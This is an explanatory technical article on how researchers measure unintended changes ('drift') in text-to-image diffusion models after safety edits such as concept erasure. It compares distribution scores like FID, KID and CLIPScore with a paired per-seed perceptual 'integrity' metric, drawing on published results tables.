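# Measuring unintended change after safety edits: paired perceptual comparison and its alternatives

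## Safety edits and the drift they can cause

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers sometimes want to stop a model from producing certain material, such as pornography, a real person's face or imitations of a particular artist. They can make a safety edit, which changes the trained model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to remove or reduce harmful behaviour. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an edit can also change pictures it was not meant to affect. In *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models*, Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek (2024) report that two existing methods for removing Van Gogh's style from a model also changed its pictures in the style of Vermeer. Researchers need to measure this unintended drift, but they do not agree on which method to use.

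Drift matters partly because testing is expensive, and what a developer has learned about the original model applies to the edited model only where behaviour has stayed the same. The problem also arises in language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a language model on insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated questions. That training was not a safety edit, but it suggests that a narrow change to the weights can affect behaviour unrelated to it.

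### From noise to picture

Most research on erasing concepts from image models concerns diffusion models. To train one, developers mix random noise into a picture and have a neural network estimate that noise from the mixture and a caption. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of the estimate. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise, a procedure called the sampler removes part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran four diffusion models with 30 to 50 such steps. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most erasure research, does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

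The prompt takes part at every step. A text encoder converts it into vectors, and layers known as cross-attention feed those vectors into the network. In practice the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = ε(xₜ, t) + α [ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)]

In this guidance formula, xₜ is the half-finished picture at step t, c is the prompt, ε is the network's noise estimate, and α, a number greater than 1, sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. One common form of erasure does little more than reverse the formula's sign.

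The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that fixes the generator's output. With some samplers, the seed also fixes the noise added at later steps, as *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* explains. The same model, prompt, settings and seed should therefore give the same picture, but Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to a software library for diffusion models, warns that even an identical seed does not guarantee this. Conde and colleagues usually got a different picture when they changed only how many images the graphics processor handled at once.

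The seed largely determines the composition of an image. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Consistency in Diffusion Models* reports that different diffusion models tend to produce nearly identical content from the same starting noise, provided the sampler adds no randomness. This suggests that a lightly edited model will produce images close to the original model's for each seed. But each sampling step works on the output of the previous one, so small differences can grow. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, warn that the effects of even a small update to the weights can spread through the sampling process and alter unrelated concepts. Measurement is needed to determine which tendency is stronger for a given edit.

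### What an edit does to the weights

Unlearning (called concept erasure when the target is a concept rather than particular training examples) starts by dividing the data into a forget set and a retain set. The forget set holds the prompts or images whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds those on which behaviour should stay the same. Ideally, the edited model would match a model trained only on the retain set. Schioppa and colleagues point out that this is impractical to verify for a large text-to-image model, so current methods only approximate it.

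The method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs only the name of the concept. They keep one frozen copy of the model and train another. The frozen copy estimates the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once with no prompt, and the difference between the two estimates points towards the concept. They then train the other copy so that, given the name c, its estimate ε′ becomes

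ε′(xₜ, c, t) = ε(xₜ, t) − η [ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t)]

which is the guidance formula with a minus sign, and with η for the strength of the erasure. After 1,000 small updates the name steers the picture away from the concept. Note that nothing in this objective refers to any other concept. Whatever happens to other painters happens because they share weights with the erased one.

Other methods add a training term for the retain set, and the contents of that set matter a good deal. Benitez Pereira and colleagues used one such method to erase the scene "football field", and scored how well pictures of other scenes still matched their prompts. The score for indoor basketball courts fell by 0.08 points when the retain set contained only sport scenes, and by 15.5 points when it contained no sport scenes. They made this comparison for only one erased scene.

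Safety fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of preferred behaviour, and it usually targets a broad class of harm. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of pictures as examples. A language model writes an unsafe prompt, then rewrites it without the unsafe element, and the image model generates a picture from each version. Training then pushes the image model towards the safe picture even when the prompt is unsafe. The loss compares how well the model and a frozen copy of it remove noise from each picture, and it falls when the model improves on the copy more for the safe picture than for the unsafe one. In effect, this trains the model to ignore part of its prompt, which could easily damage it in general, so Liu and colleagues add a second term that favours the safe picture for the safe prompt as well. They train a set of small add-on matrices for each category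 of harm, then merge the sets into a single update covering 723 concepts. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes how developers train language models in much the same way, with a refusal as the preferred response and a harmful answer as the rejected one.

### What counts as drift

Research on correcting facts in language models provides the clearest vocabulary for describing drift. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. If an edit updates the British prime minister to Boris Johnson, the scope includes rewordings of "Who is the UK PM?" and also the question "Is Theresa May the UK PM?" Unintended drift is then any change the edit causes in the model's behaviour on inputs outside the scope.

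*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, turns the absence of drift into a quantity called locality:

Loc = E [ 1{f′(x) = f(x)} ], taken over inputs x outside the scope

where f is the original model, f′ is the edited one, and the term in the brackets equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they do not. Locality is thus the share of out-of-scope inputs on which nothing changed. For short factual answers this works well enough. For pictures a single altered pixel breaks the equality, so any useful measure has to put some graded notion of difference in its place.

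Drift and failure to erase the target are separate problems. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes, one at a time, and ran a classifier on the resulting images. The "church" edit mostly failed. The classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures that should have shown one, down from 73.8% before the edit, which tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.7% to 71.6%. The "French horn" edit succeeded, cutting recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. A drift figure means little without an erasure figure beside it, because an edit that did nothing would show no drift.

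Drift can occur without any loss of quality. In *All but One*, Hong, Lee and Woo compared several ways of erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion. They measured FID, which scores how closely a collection of generated images resembles a collection of real ones (lower is better), and the structural similarity between the edited and original models' pictures, where 1 means identical. Their own method improved FID slightly, from 13.59 to 13.19, yet the similarity score was 0.762. The method of Gandikota and colleagues worsened FID only to 14.27, but its similarity score was 0.231. As a collection, its pictures were nearly as good as the original model's, but they were evidently different pictures. Benitez Pereira and colleagues study interference, their term for the unintended degradation of concepts that the model should have retained. Interference is narrower than drift because it includes only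 harmful changes.

Some changes beyond the literal target of an edit are also intended. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) hold that erasing "car" should also remove "red car", but that erasing "red car" should leave "red bus" alone. In their tests, erasing "red car" affected "red bus" too. Gandikota and colleagues make scope depend on the purpose of the edit. An artist's style should disappear only when the prompt names the artist, so they retrain only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters. Nudity should disappear whether or not the prompt mentions it, so for that they retrain the other layers. When they tried the second method on Van Gogh, pictures in other artists' styles also lost aspects of his style. Such a broad effect is intended when the edit removes nudity but is drift when it removes an artist's style,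 so the pictures alone can't show whether a change is drift.

### Borderline cases

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous". If an edit targets Van Gogh's style, for example, it is unclear whether the picture should change when a prompt asks for a post-impressionist wheat field without naming him. For objects, a hierarchy of names helps. Saha and colleagues specify that the target and everything beneath it in the hierarchy should be erased and everything else preserved. Benitez Pereira and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that no concept in a test contain another, so "George W. Bush" and "the USA president during 9/11" cannot both appear.

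Neither device helps much with styles or harm. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and one more picture, then asked how confident they were, on a scale of one to five, that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged 3.85 and works by a similar artist 3.16, so the viewers did not distinguish sharply between the artists' styles. Liu and colleagues run into the same problem with knives, which are harmless in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. The most workable answer is probably for editors to declare the scope before they measure anything, and to report disputed neighbours separately from the forget and retain sets.

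A safety edit can also change a picture without making it worse. After Schioppa and colleagues erased cats from their model, one method produced a frog with grass under it that the original picture did not have. This raised the measured perceptual distance, although there was nothing wrong with the frog. For that prompt and seed, the output has drifted. But suppose that over many seeds the edited model put grass under frogs exactly as often as the original did. The distribution of pictures would then be unchanged, and only the assignment of pictures to seeds would differ. A user who reuses a seed to keep a layout would notice this at once, but one who draws a new seed every time never would. Researchers studying drift therefore have to say whether by "behaviour" they mean the individual output or the distribution of outputs.

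Images can differ for reasons other than a safety edit, and those differences are not drift, however large they look. Conde and colleagues obtained what they call a "different but equally valid image" with no edit, just by generating it in a batch with others.

Finally, an edit may improve concepts it was not meant to change. Benitez Pereira and colleagues report that for 2.7% of the concepts they erased, pictures of similar concepts improved slightly. The strongest case was the racing driver Michael Schumacher, whose removal improved pictures of his fellow driver Rubens Barrichello, but also of the American politician Donald Rumsfeld. They allow that these improvements may be statistical anomalies, which seems quite likely, since a two-sided test at the 5% level would flag about 2.5% of cases in this direction by chance.

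Such improvements, if real, still count as drift. Hong and colleagues treat the model before erasure as the "oracle", so any unintended deviation from it is a fault. A measure that lets gains offset losses can hide both. In the football-field experiment, with the standard retain set, the score for pharmacies rose by 3.3 points while the score for indoor basketball courts fell by 12.4. It is better to count both changes and report their direction.

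### What a measure has to settle

To measure drift, researchers must choose what to compare against, which prompts to use, and who or what judges whether the outputs differ. Many studies leave these choices implicit.

The original model is the natural point of comparison, but not the only one. If the ideal of unlearning is taken literally, the right comparison is with a model that never saw the forget set, and that model might well differ from the original on Vermeer too. Hong and colleagues use FID to compare generated pictures with real photographs, so it can improve while the edited model's pictures move away from the original's.

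The choice of prompts can determine the result. Saha and colleagues found that concepts closer to the erased one suffered more, so an average over unrelated objects will understate the damage. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, notes that earlier work typically tested on unrelated objects, and it adds non-target concepts that look similar to the target. Test prompts that overlap with the retain set used in training would presumably also understate the damage, as the basketball court example suggests.

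If a frog in an image moves slightly to the left, a pixel-by-pixel comparison will register a large change, while a classifier that checks only for the presence of a frog will register none. People could reasonably agree with either result, depending on whether they wanted that particular picture or any picture of a frog.

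## Scores that compare whole collections of images

Distribution-level scores measure how closely the edited model's images, as a group, resemble the right group of images. They are enough for someone who would accept any picture of a frog and so does not need to compare each of the edited model's frogs with the original's. Papers on concept erasure often report two of these scores, FID and KID, along with a related score, CLIPScore.

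### How the scores work

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to measure the progress of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. They ran each image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They recorded the activity of the network's last pooling layer instead of the category. This gives 2,048 numbers per image, called the image's features, which reflect objects and textures more than the exact position of pixels.

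For each collection of images, they then computed the average m of these lists and the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For two collections, numbered 1 and 2,

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the trace term is zero when the covariances are equal. For a single feature with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two collections, the formula reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

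FID fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each collection and measures the distance between the two Gaussians. Heusel and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it assumes the least about the data once the mean and covariance are known. To test the score, they damaged celebrity photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily as the damage increased.

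Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, which keeps the Inception features but drops the Gaussians. It starts from a measure of similarity between two images with features x and y:

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

Here x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and d is the number of features. KID is the average similarity of pairs within the first collection, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average of pairs that take one image from each. The within-collection averages exclude pairs of an image with itself. If both collections come from the same distribution, pairs across collections are as similar on average as pairs within them, and the terms cancel. Estimates then scatter around zero, so a KID can be slightly negative.

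CLIPScore compares a picture with a text. It uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, which converts pictures and texts into vectors and gives matching ones similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score for a text vector c and an image vector v as

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. In practice it runs from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 scales this to roughly 0 to 1. Many papers report the cosine without the factor, so a CLIP score of 0.31 in one paper and 0.78 in another can come from the same pictures. Researchers average the score over all the pictures in a collection, so CLIPScore does not strictly compare two collections. Like FID and KID, however, it does not use information about which original picture corresponds to which edited one.

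Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to judge captions. On one set of photographs with expert ratings, its rank correlation with the experts was 0.512, against 0.449 for SPICE, an established measure that requires human-written reference captions. That task varies the caption for a fixed photograph, whereas a study of drift varies the generated image for a fixed text, so the original validation supports this use only indirectly.

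### What the scores compare against

FID and KID need a reference collection, usually of real photographs, and the choice of collection changes what they measure. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares each edited model's pictures with photographs from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes. A low FID then means that the model still produces realistic pictures of ordinary things.

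A similar FID before and after an edit does not mean that the model has stayed the same. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, erased nudity from Stable Diffusion and computed FID against COCO. The original model scored 26.06, and a version edited with UCE, a method that recalculates the cross-attention weights in a single step, scored 27.94. The difference of 1.88 is the change in the model's FID against the photographs, which can be much smaller than the FID between the two models. Suppose that, on a single feature, the photographs average 0, the original model's pictures 5 and the edited model's pictures −5, all with the same spread. Both models then have an FID of 25 against the photographs, and an FID of 100 against each other.

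The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so the two models' scores limit how far apart the models can be. With scores of 26.06 and 27.94, the FID between the original and edited models could be anywhere from about 0.03 to about 108, which is too wide a range to be useful. The KID results are no easier to interpret. The gentler version of Chen and colleagues' method had a KID of 0.0155 against COCO, marginally better than the original model's 0.0156, but its FID was worse by 1.27.

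The alternative is to use the original model's pictures as the reference, so the score measures how much the collection has changed. *FullFlow* (2026), which retrains an image generator so that it can also write captions, calculates FID this way, using reference pictures from the base model with the same prompts, seed and settings. Chen and colleagues do the same with KID when they erase objects, using 200 pictures per concept. On concepts that should have survived, their own method scored 0.0009. The version of Gandikota and colleagues' method that retrains only the cross-attention layers scored 0.0058, and the version that retrains the other layers scored 0.0084. That last result fits the broader effect that Gandikota and colleagues saw with Van Gogh.

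The original model scored −0.0025 against itself in that experiment, probably because both collections held the same images. Each image is then paired with its own copy in the comparisons between collections but not in those within a collection, which pushes the score below zero. If the edited models used the same seeds, "no change" corresponds to −0.0025 rather than zero, and the ratios between the methods' scores slightly overstate the gaps.

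Comparing the edited model's images with the original model's measures any change, so even an improvement raises the score. To test whether the edited model is still good, the comparison should be with photographs. CLIPScore compares each image with its prompt to test whether it still shows what the user asked for. It does not measure details the prompt leaves out, such as lighting or a person's age.

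### The case for comparing collections

The best argument for these scores is that they are insensitive to changes many users would never notice. If an edit only changes which seeds produce grass under the frog, and not how many do, FID against the original stays near zero, whereas a paired comparison would show a difference for many seeds.

These scores also require no matched seeds. This matters when a model is available only through an interface that hides the seed, or when two models have different architectures and the same seed has no common meaning. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) could compare thirteen image generators from several families in one table because FID needs only a set of images from each. In unlearning, these scores would also allow a comparison with the theoretical ideal, a model trained without the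 forget set.

Comparing whole collections can reveal a loss of variety that no single image shows. Suppose an edited model draws the same church for every seed. Each image still looks good and matches its prompt, so CLIPScore is unchanged. But if churches used to vary with a standard deviation of 2 on some feature and now do not vary at all, that feature alone adds (2 − 0)² = 4 to the FID for churches.

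### Two changes that disappear in the pool

Researchers usually pool pictures from thousands of prompts before they compute FID. Imagine that an edited model swaps two prompts, drawing a dog for "a cat" and a cat for "a dog". Let there be a single feature, equal to 0 for every cat and 10 for every dog, and 100 pictures per prompt. The original model's 200 pictures have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. The edited model's 200 pictures have the same mean and standard deviation, because they are the same pictures under different prompts. The pooled FID is

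(5 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² = 0

even though every output is wrong. For each prompt taken separately, FID is (10 − 0)² + (0 − 0)² = 100. Better features would not help, and neither would KID, since the information about which prompt produced which picture is gone before the calculation starts.

CLIPScore would catch this swap. If the cosine is 0.30 for a matching picture and 0.20 for the wrong animal, the average score drops from 0.75 to 0.50. Hessel and colleagues tested something close to this by changing one noun in a caption, for example "motorcycle" to "bicycle", and the true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. But FID and CLIPScore could both miss other changes that users would care about. For example, a model that used to draw women for "a nurse" and men for "a surgeon" might now do the reverse. All the pictures would still match their prompts, and the pool would have the same mix of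 people.

The remedy is to take the prompt into account, either by scoring each prompt or concept separately, as Chen and colleagues do with KID, or by using a conditional score. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) proposes a conditional score called cFreD.

Pooling also hides damage to rare subjects. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 test prompts, or 0.8%, ask for a camera, and that an edit ruins the cameras and nothing else. On one feature, all pictures originally have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the edit moves the cameras to a mean of 5. For the cameras alone, FID is 25. In the pool, the mean moves by only 0.008 × 5 = 0.04, and the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.095. The pooled FID is therefore

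0.04² + 0.095² ≈ 0.011

which is less than a two-thousandth of the camera score. An average of CLIPScores shrinks the damage only in proportion to its share, so a fall of 0.3 on the cameras lowers the overall average by 0.0024.

If only one subject changes, the pooled KID is that subject's own KID multiplied by the square of its share of the images. Chen and colleagues' method gave the objects it erased on purpose an average KID of 0.09. An edit that accidentally destroyed cameras just as thoroughly would raise the pooled KID by about 0.000006, well below the 0.0001 precision to which the paper reports KID.

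Li and colleagues saw something similar when they erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion. They computed FID on 10,000 COCO captions, then used a CLIP-based classifier to check whether the edited models could still draw objects that resemble guns or appear in similar settings. In the table below, ESD is the method of Gandikota and colleagues, and Co-Erasing learns from pictures of the target as well as its name.

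| Model | FID against COCO | Camera recognised | Phone recognised | Umbrella recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not given | 92.54% | 97.96% | 96.30% |
| ESD | 31.76 | 68.25% | 79.59% | 92.59% |
| UCE | 35.56 | 87.30% | 93.88% | 94.44% |
| Co-Erasing | 35.94 | 39.68% | 53.06% | 55.56% |

UCE and Co-Erasing have nearly the same FID, but one preserved most cameras and the other lost more than half of them. ESD has the best FID of the three but did worse than UCE on all of these objects. Li and colleagues designed the recognition test, and their own erasure method comes out ahead on it, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. That would hardly explain a 48-point gap on cameras, though. Li and colleagues point out that most COCO subjects have little to do with the erased concept. When Heusel and colleagues tested FID by mixing foreign pictures into a collection, the smallest share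 they tried was 25%, so the original evidence for FID doesn't cover damage this rare.

### Sample size and the Gaussian assumption

Computing FID separately for cameras, phones and other categories would avoid diluting the score, but FID is unreliable with few pictures. Two random samples almost never have the same average, even when they come from the same source, and because the formula squares the difference, this sampling error always raises the score. Estimating the covariance matrix adds further error, because with 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

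Bińkowski and colleagues measured this bias on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images divided into training and test sets. The two sets should be alike, so the true distance between them is presumably zero. With 2,000 images, KID was essentially zero, but FID was still large. With 10,000, FID was about 8.1 and still falling. They also showed that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

The same effect appears in the scores Lin and colleagues report for their thirteen generators, first on 5,000 COCO captions and then on 10,000. Doubling the number of pictures improved every generator's FID by 5.5 to 6.2 points. That is about three times the FID gap between Chen and colleagues' original and UCE-edited models, so FIDs from different papers can be compared only if both papers used the same number of pictures.

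Using the same number of images for each model does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the bias also depends on the distributions. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which FID reliably ranked two models in the wrong order from 50,000 samples. Repeated estimates agree closely with each other even when they are all far from the true value, so a small error bar does not show that an estimate is accurate.

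KID is therefore the better of the two for measuring drift on individual subjects. Using the same seeds for both models can also help, because if the edit has changed nothing, the models produce identical pictures and FID is exactly zero at any sample size. But one of the main attractions of the method is that it doesn't need matched pictures, and a researcher who has them could compare them directly.

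The Gaussian assumption causes a separate problem. Inception features cannot follow a bell curve because they are never negative, and Bińkowski and colleagues note that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. More importantly, FID compares only means and covariances. Suppose an edit changes a feature from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to one that takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often. FID does not change. KID's cubic formula also accounts for skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, but it does not detect this change either because both distributions are symmetric.

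*M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated medical scans, avoids this problem by replacing the cubic formula with a Gaussian kernel, under which similarity falls as the squared distance between two images' features grows. With enough data, the score is zero only if the two distributions of features are identical. It still can't detect a change that the features don't capture.

### Newer features and human judgement

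Inception learned its features from ImageNet's categories. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) reports that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found in 2022 that patterns resembling those categories strongly influence FID, and proposed using CLIP features instead. The choice of features can reverse a ranking. In *BRICS* (2023), Projected GAN had the best FID of the methods compared but the worst score with CLIP features. Inception also takes small images as input, so Lin and colleagues had to shrink theirs from 1,024 pixels on a side to 299, which discards more than nine tenths of the pixels and much of the fine detail.

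CMMD, a successor by Jayasumana and colleagues, combines CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel, and *FullFlow* reports it beside FID. Other scores use DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) lists the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features beside the rate at which people mistook generated images for real ones. Among nine older generators in its table, the distance fell from 1,301 for the worst to 306 for the best, while the human error rate rose from 9% to 39%, with one clear exception to the trend. The two measures agree well, but across a very wide range of quality. A careful safety edit would presumably cause a much smaller change, which the distance might not detect.

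The older scores agree less with human judgments. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), FID ranked CogView2 first, while human raters ranked Stable Diffusion first for realism and CogView2 third. CLIPScore scored two models' images higher than real photographs paired with their own captions, although the raters considered the photographs the best matches. In the paper that proposes cFreD, a weighted sum of FID and CLIPScore tuned on COCO reproduced human rankings with 60% accuracy on that dataset. On a second dataset, the same sum reached 30%, less than either score alone.

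People in these studies judged realism, preference or how well an image matched its text. They did not judge whether two models produce similar collections, so even perfect agreement with their judgments would support using a score to measure quality, but not yet to measure drift.

The clearest recent case of automatic scores contradicting human raters involves FLUX, a widely used image model that normally works in about 25 steps and has a faster one-step version. Lin and colleagues showed raters pairs of pictures and subtracted the share of comparisons that the one-step version lost from the share it won. The result was −36.6% for visual quality, −24.4% for the structure of objects and bodies, and −2.8% for the match with the prompt. Every automatic score, however, favoured the one-step version. On 5,000 COCO captions, it had a better FID than the 25-step version (24.9 against 31.8) and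 a better CLIP score (33.7 against 32.9, with cosines multiplied by 100). It also did better on a variant of FID computed on full-resolution crops from the centre of each picture.

The scores did detect some damage in the same study. Raters judged a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 far worse than its parent, and its FID was 61.6, compared with 25.1 for the parent. Raters judged the visual quality of the one-step SDXL-Turbo almost as harshly, but its FID rose only from 25.1 to 28.4 and its CLIP score hardly changed. Only the score on full-resolution crops showed the problem, rising from 28.7 to 66.0. A large rise in FID is therefore good evidence that an edit has damaged a model, but FID can rise only slightly, or even improve, when people can see the damage immediately.

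## Comparing the two models on the same prompt and seed

Anyone who has both the original and the edited model can give them the same prompt and seed and compare the two pictures. If the edit had no effect on that prompt, the pictures should be identical. If they differ, a perceptual distance can measure by how much, even when the edited model's pictures, taken as a set, are just as good as the original's. The average distance over many such pairs measures drift.

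*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced UCE, already reported the average distance between the two models' pictures in the styles of artists the edit should have left alone. But Schioppa and colleagues at Google DeepMind were the first to define the measure clearly, name it and argue that it should supplement FID and CLIPScore.

### The integrity metric

They call the measure integrity, and define it as

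I = E [ d( G(c, g), G′(c, g) ) ]

where G(c, g) is the original model's picture for prompt c and seed g, G′(c, g) is the edited model's picture, and d is a perceptual distance. E is the average over retain prompts and seeds. For d they use LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activity they cause in a neural network, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain pixel distance would also fit the formula. Despite the name, a lower integrity score is better, and the original model scores 0 against itself.

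The code takes a list of retain prompts and a list of seeds. For each prompt, it generates one image with the original model and one with the edited model, using the same seed for both, and computes the LPIPS distance between them. The integrity score is the mean of these distances. Each prompt gets only one seed, so the score measures change across the retain set as a whole and is weak evidence about any single prompt.

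Schioppa and colleagues considered computing FID separately for painters, animals, furniture and so on. They rejected this because collecting the subsets takes work, FID's scale can differ between subsets, and a list of scores may not rank two models. A single average does rank them, but it doesn't show when one model is better on painters and worse on animals.

They also wanted to train models to keep the score low. Doing so directly would be expensive, since every update would require a full run of the sampler and then a calculation back through all its steps and the LPIPS network. They therefore rely on two observations: pictures that are close in pixels are also close in LPIPS, and models that estimate similar noise produce pictures that are close in pixels. This leads to a much cheaper training loss,

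L = β E ‖ε′(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, c, t)‖²

with ε′ for the edited model's noise estimate, ε for the original's, and β = 10. The half-finished picture xₜ comes from adding noise to a retain picture, so each update needs a single noise estimate from each model and no sampling at all.

The loss compares the models on the same half-finished picture, whereas in actual generation their half-finished pictures gradually diverge. Research on quantization, which speeds up a model by computing with fewer bits, gives some idea of how much this matters. Lewandowski, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *TMPDiff*, describe the divergence with the formula

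δₜ₋₁ = Aₜ δₜ + Bₜ eₜ

Here δₜ is the gap between the two half-finished pictures at step t, and eₜ is the new error the quantized model makes at that step. Aₜ and Bₜ depend on the sampler, and Aₜ also depends on the network. The gap starts at zero because both models receive the same noise. As long as the errors are small, the final gap is their sum, with each error carried through the remaining steps. Lewandowski and colleagues quantized different combinations of steps in a model called Sana, and ranking the combinations by the sum of their single-step effects gave almost the same order as ranking them by final gap. The final gap's rank correlation with LPIPS was 0.90 for Sana and 0.82 for a second model. These results support both observations fairly well for small changes, but rounding errors may not behave like the effects of a safety edit.

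### Seven erasure methods compared

Schioppa and colleagues compared five existing methods with two new ones, Saddle and OVW, on a diffusion model they trained themselves, with 2 billion parameters and pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. In separate experiments they erased a celebrity, Van Gogh's style and cats. Both new methods use the loss L. Saddle trains the model to get worse at removing noise from forget pictures. OVW (for "overwrite") trains it to produce a plain grey background for forget prompts, and gives extra protection to 256 "help" prompts that are close to the forget set.

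The results for Van Gogh are below. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100, and the last column shows how often a classifier still recognised Van Gogh's style in images generated from forget prompts.

| Method | Treatment of the retain set | FID | CLIPScore | Integrity distance | Style recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 9.21 | 29.5 | 0 | 100% |
| NegGrad | none | 23.3 | 29.4 | 0.32 | 0.06% |
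| ESD | none | 14.2 | 28.1 | 0.33 | 0.90% |
| SalUn | none, but edits only selected weights | 13.2 | 28.3 | 0.32 | 0.89% |
| EraseDiff | further training on retain pictures | 9.0 | 29.6 | 0.21 | under 0.01% |
| SA | further training, with a penalty for moving important weights | 9.7 | 29.3 | 0.20 | under 0.01% |
| Saddle | loss L | 9.4 | 29.4 | 0.09 | 2.47% |
| OVW | loss L, plus help prompts | 9.0 | 29.6 | 0.08 | under 0.01% |

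EraseDiff and OVW have the same FID and CLIPScore and erase equally thoroughly, so the usual measures don't distinguish them. But the integrity distance is 0.21 for EraseDiff and 0.08 for OVW. The example pictures fit this difference; in them, EraseDiff damaged Vermeer's style, while OVW kept it.

The likely reason is that EraseDiff keeps training on real images from the retain set. This keeps the model good at generating such images, but many different models would be equally good at it, and nothing holds the edited model close to the original. OVW, by contrast, has to reproduce the original model's noise estimates.

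The scores disagree even more in the cat experiment. EraseDiff reached an FID of 8.3, better than the original model's 9.21, although a classifier still found cats in 88% of the pictures that should no longer have contained them. Its integrity distance was 0.26, so it had also changed the pictures it was supposed to keep. OVW had an integrity distance of 0.12 and left cats in 9% of pictures, but its FID was 11.3. Schioppa and colleagues suggest that people notice FID differences above 1, and by that standard OVW's increase of 2.1 over the original model would be noticeable. In the celebrity experiment, OVW drifted least, but the celebrity remained recognisable in 10.9% of pictures, more than with any other method.

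These numbers warrant caution because Saddle and OVW train on a close relative of the metric used to judge them, while none of the five older methods tries to reproduce the original's pictures. Their advantage therefore confirms that the loss works as intended, but not that the metric captures something users care about. One piece of evidence doesn't depend on LPIPS. When Schioppa and colleagues trained on generated retain pictures, using L instead of the ordinary training loss improved FID by 3.8 points for the celebrity, 1.4 for Van Gogh and 3.9 for cats, so staying close to the original apparently protects quality as well.

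The run-to-run variation is also hard to judge. Schioppa and colleagues estimated the variance of the integrity distance from three runs and report that it was at most 0.02. A variance of 0.02 would mean a standard deviation of 0.14, which is larger than the gap of 0.13 between EraseDiff and OVW. They probably mean that the scores varied by about 0.02, since they call their improvements statistically significant. In that case, the gap between EraseDiff and OVW is too large to be explained by run-to-run variation, but the difference between Saddle and OVW is not. They don't report how many prompts went into each score.

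They also did not check the metric against human observers. The evidence that it tracks visible changes is a few rows of example pictures with LPIPS values. Gandikota and colleagues did at least show their 13 participants pictures in styles that the edit should have left alone, but the participants judged whether the pictures looked like the artist's real work, not whether the edit had changed them.

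Finally, the contrast between EraseDiff and OVW combines two differences between the measures. FID here compares pooled pictures with real ones, and the integrity metric compares matched pictures with the original model's. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* gives a hint of how much the choice of reference matters on its own. After erasing nudity with three methods, it reports an FID against photographs, an FID against the original model's pictures, and the paired LPIPS distance:

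| Method | FID against photographs | FID against the original | Paired LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, retraining all but the cross-attention layers | 14.16 | 3.73 | 0.23 |
| ESD, retraining the cross-attention layers | 14.45 | 2.33 | 0.18 |
| UCE | 14.84 | 1.82 | 0.12 |

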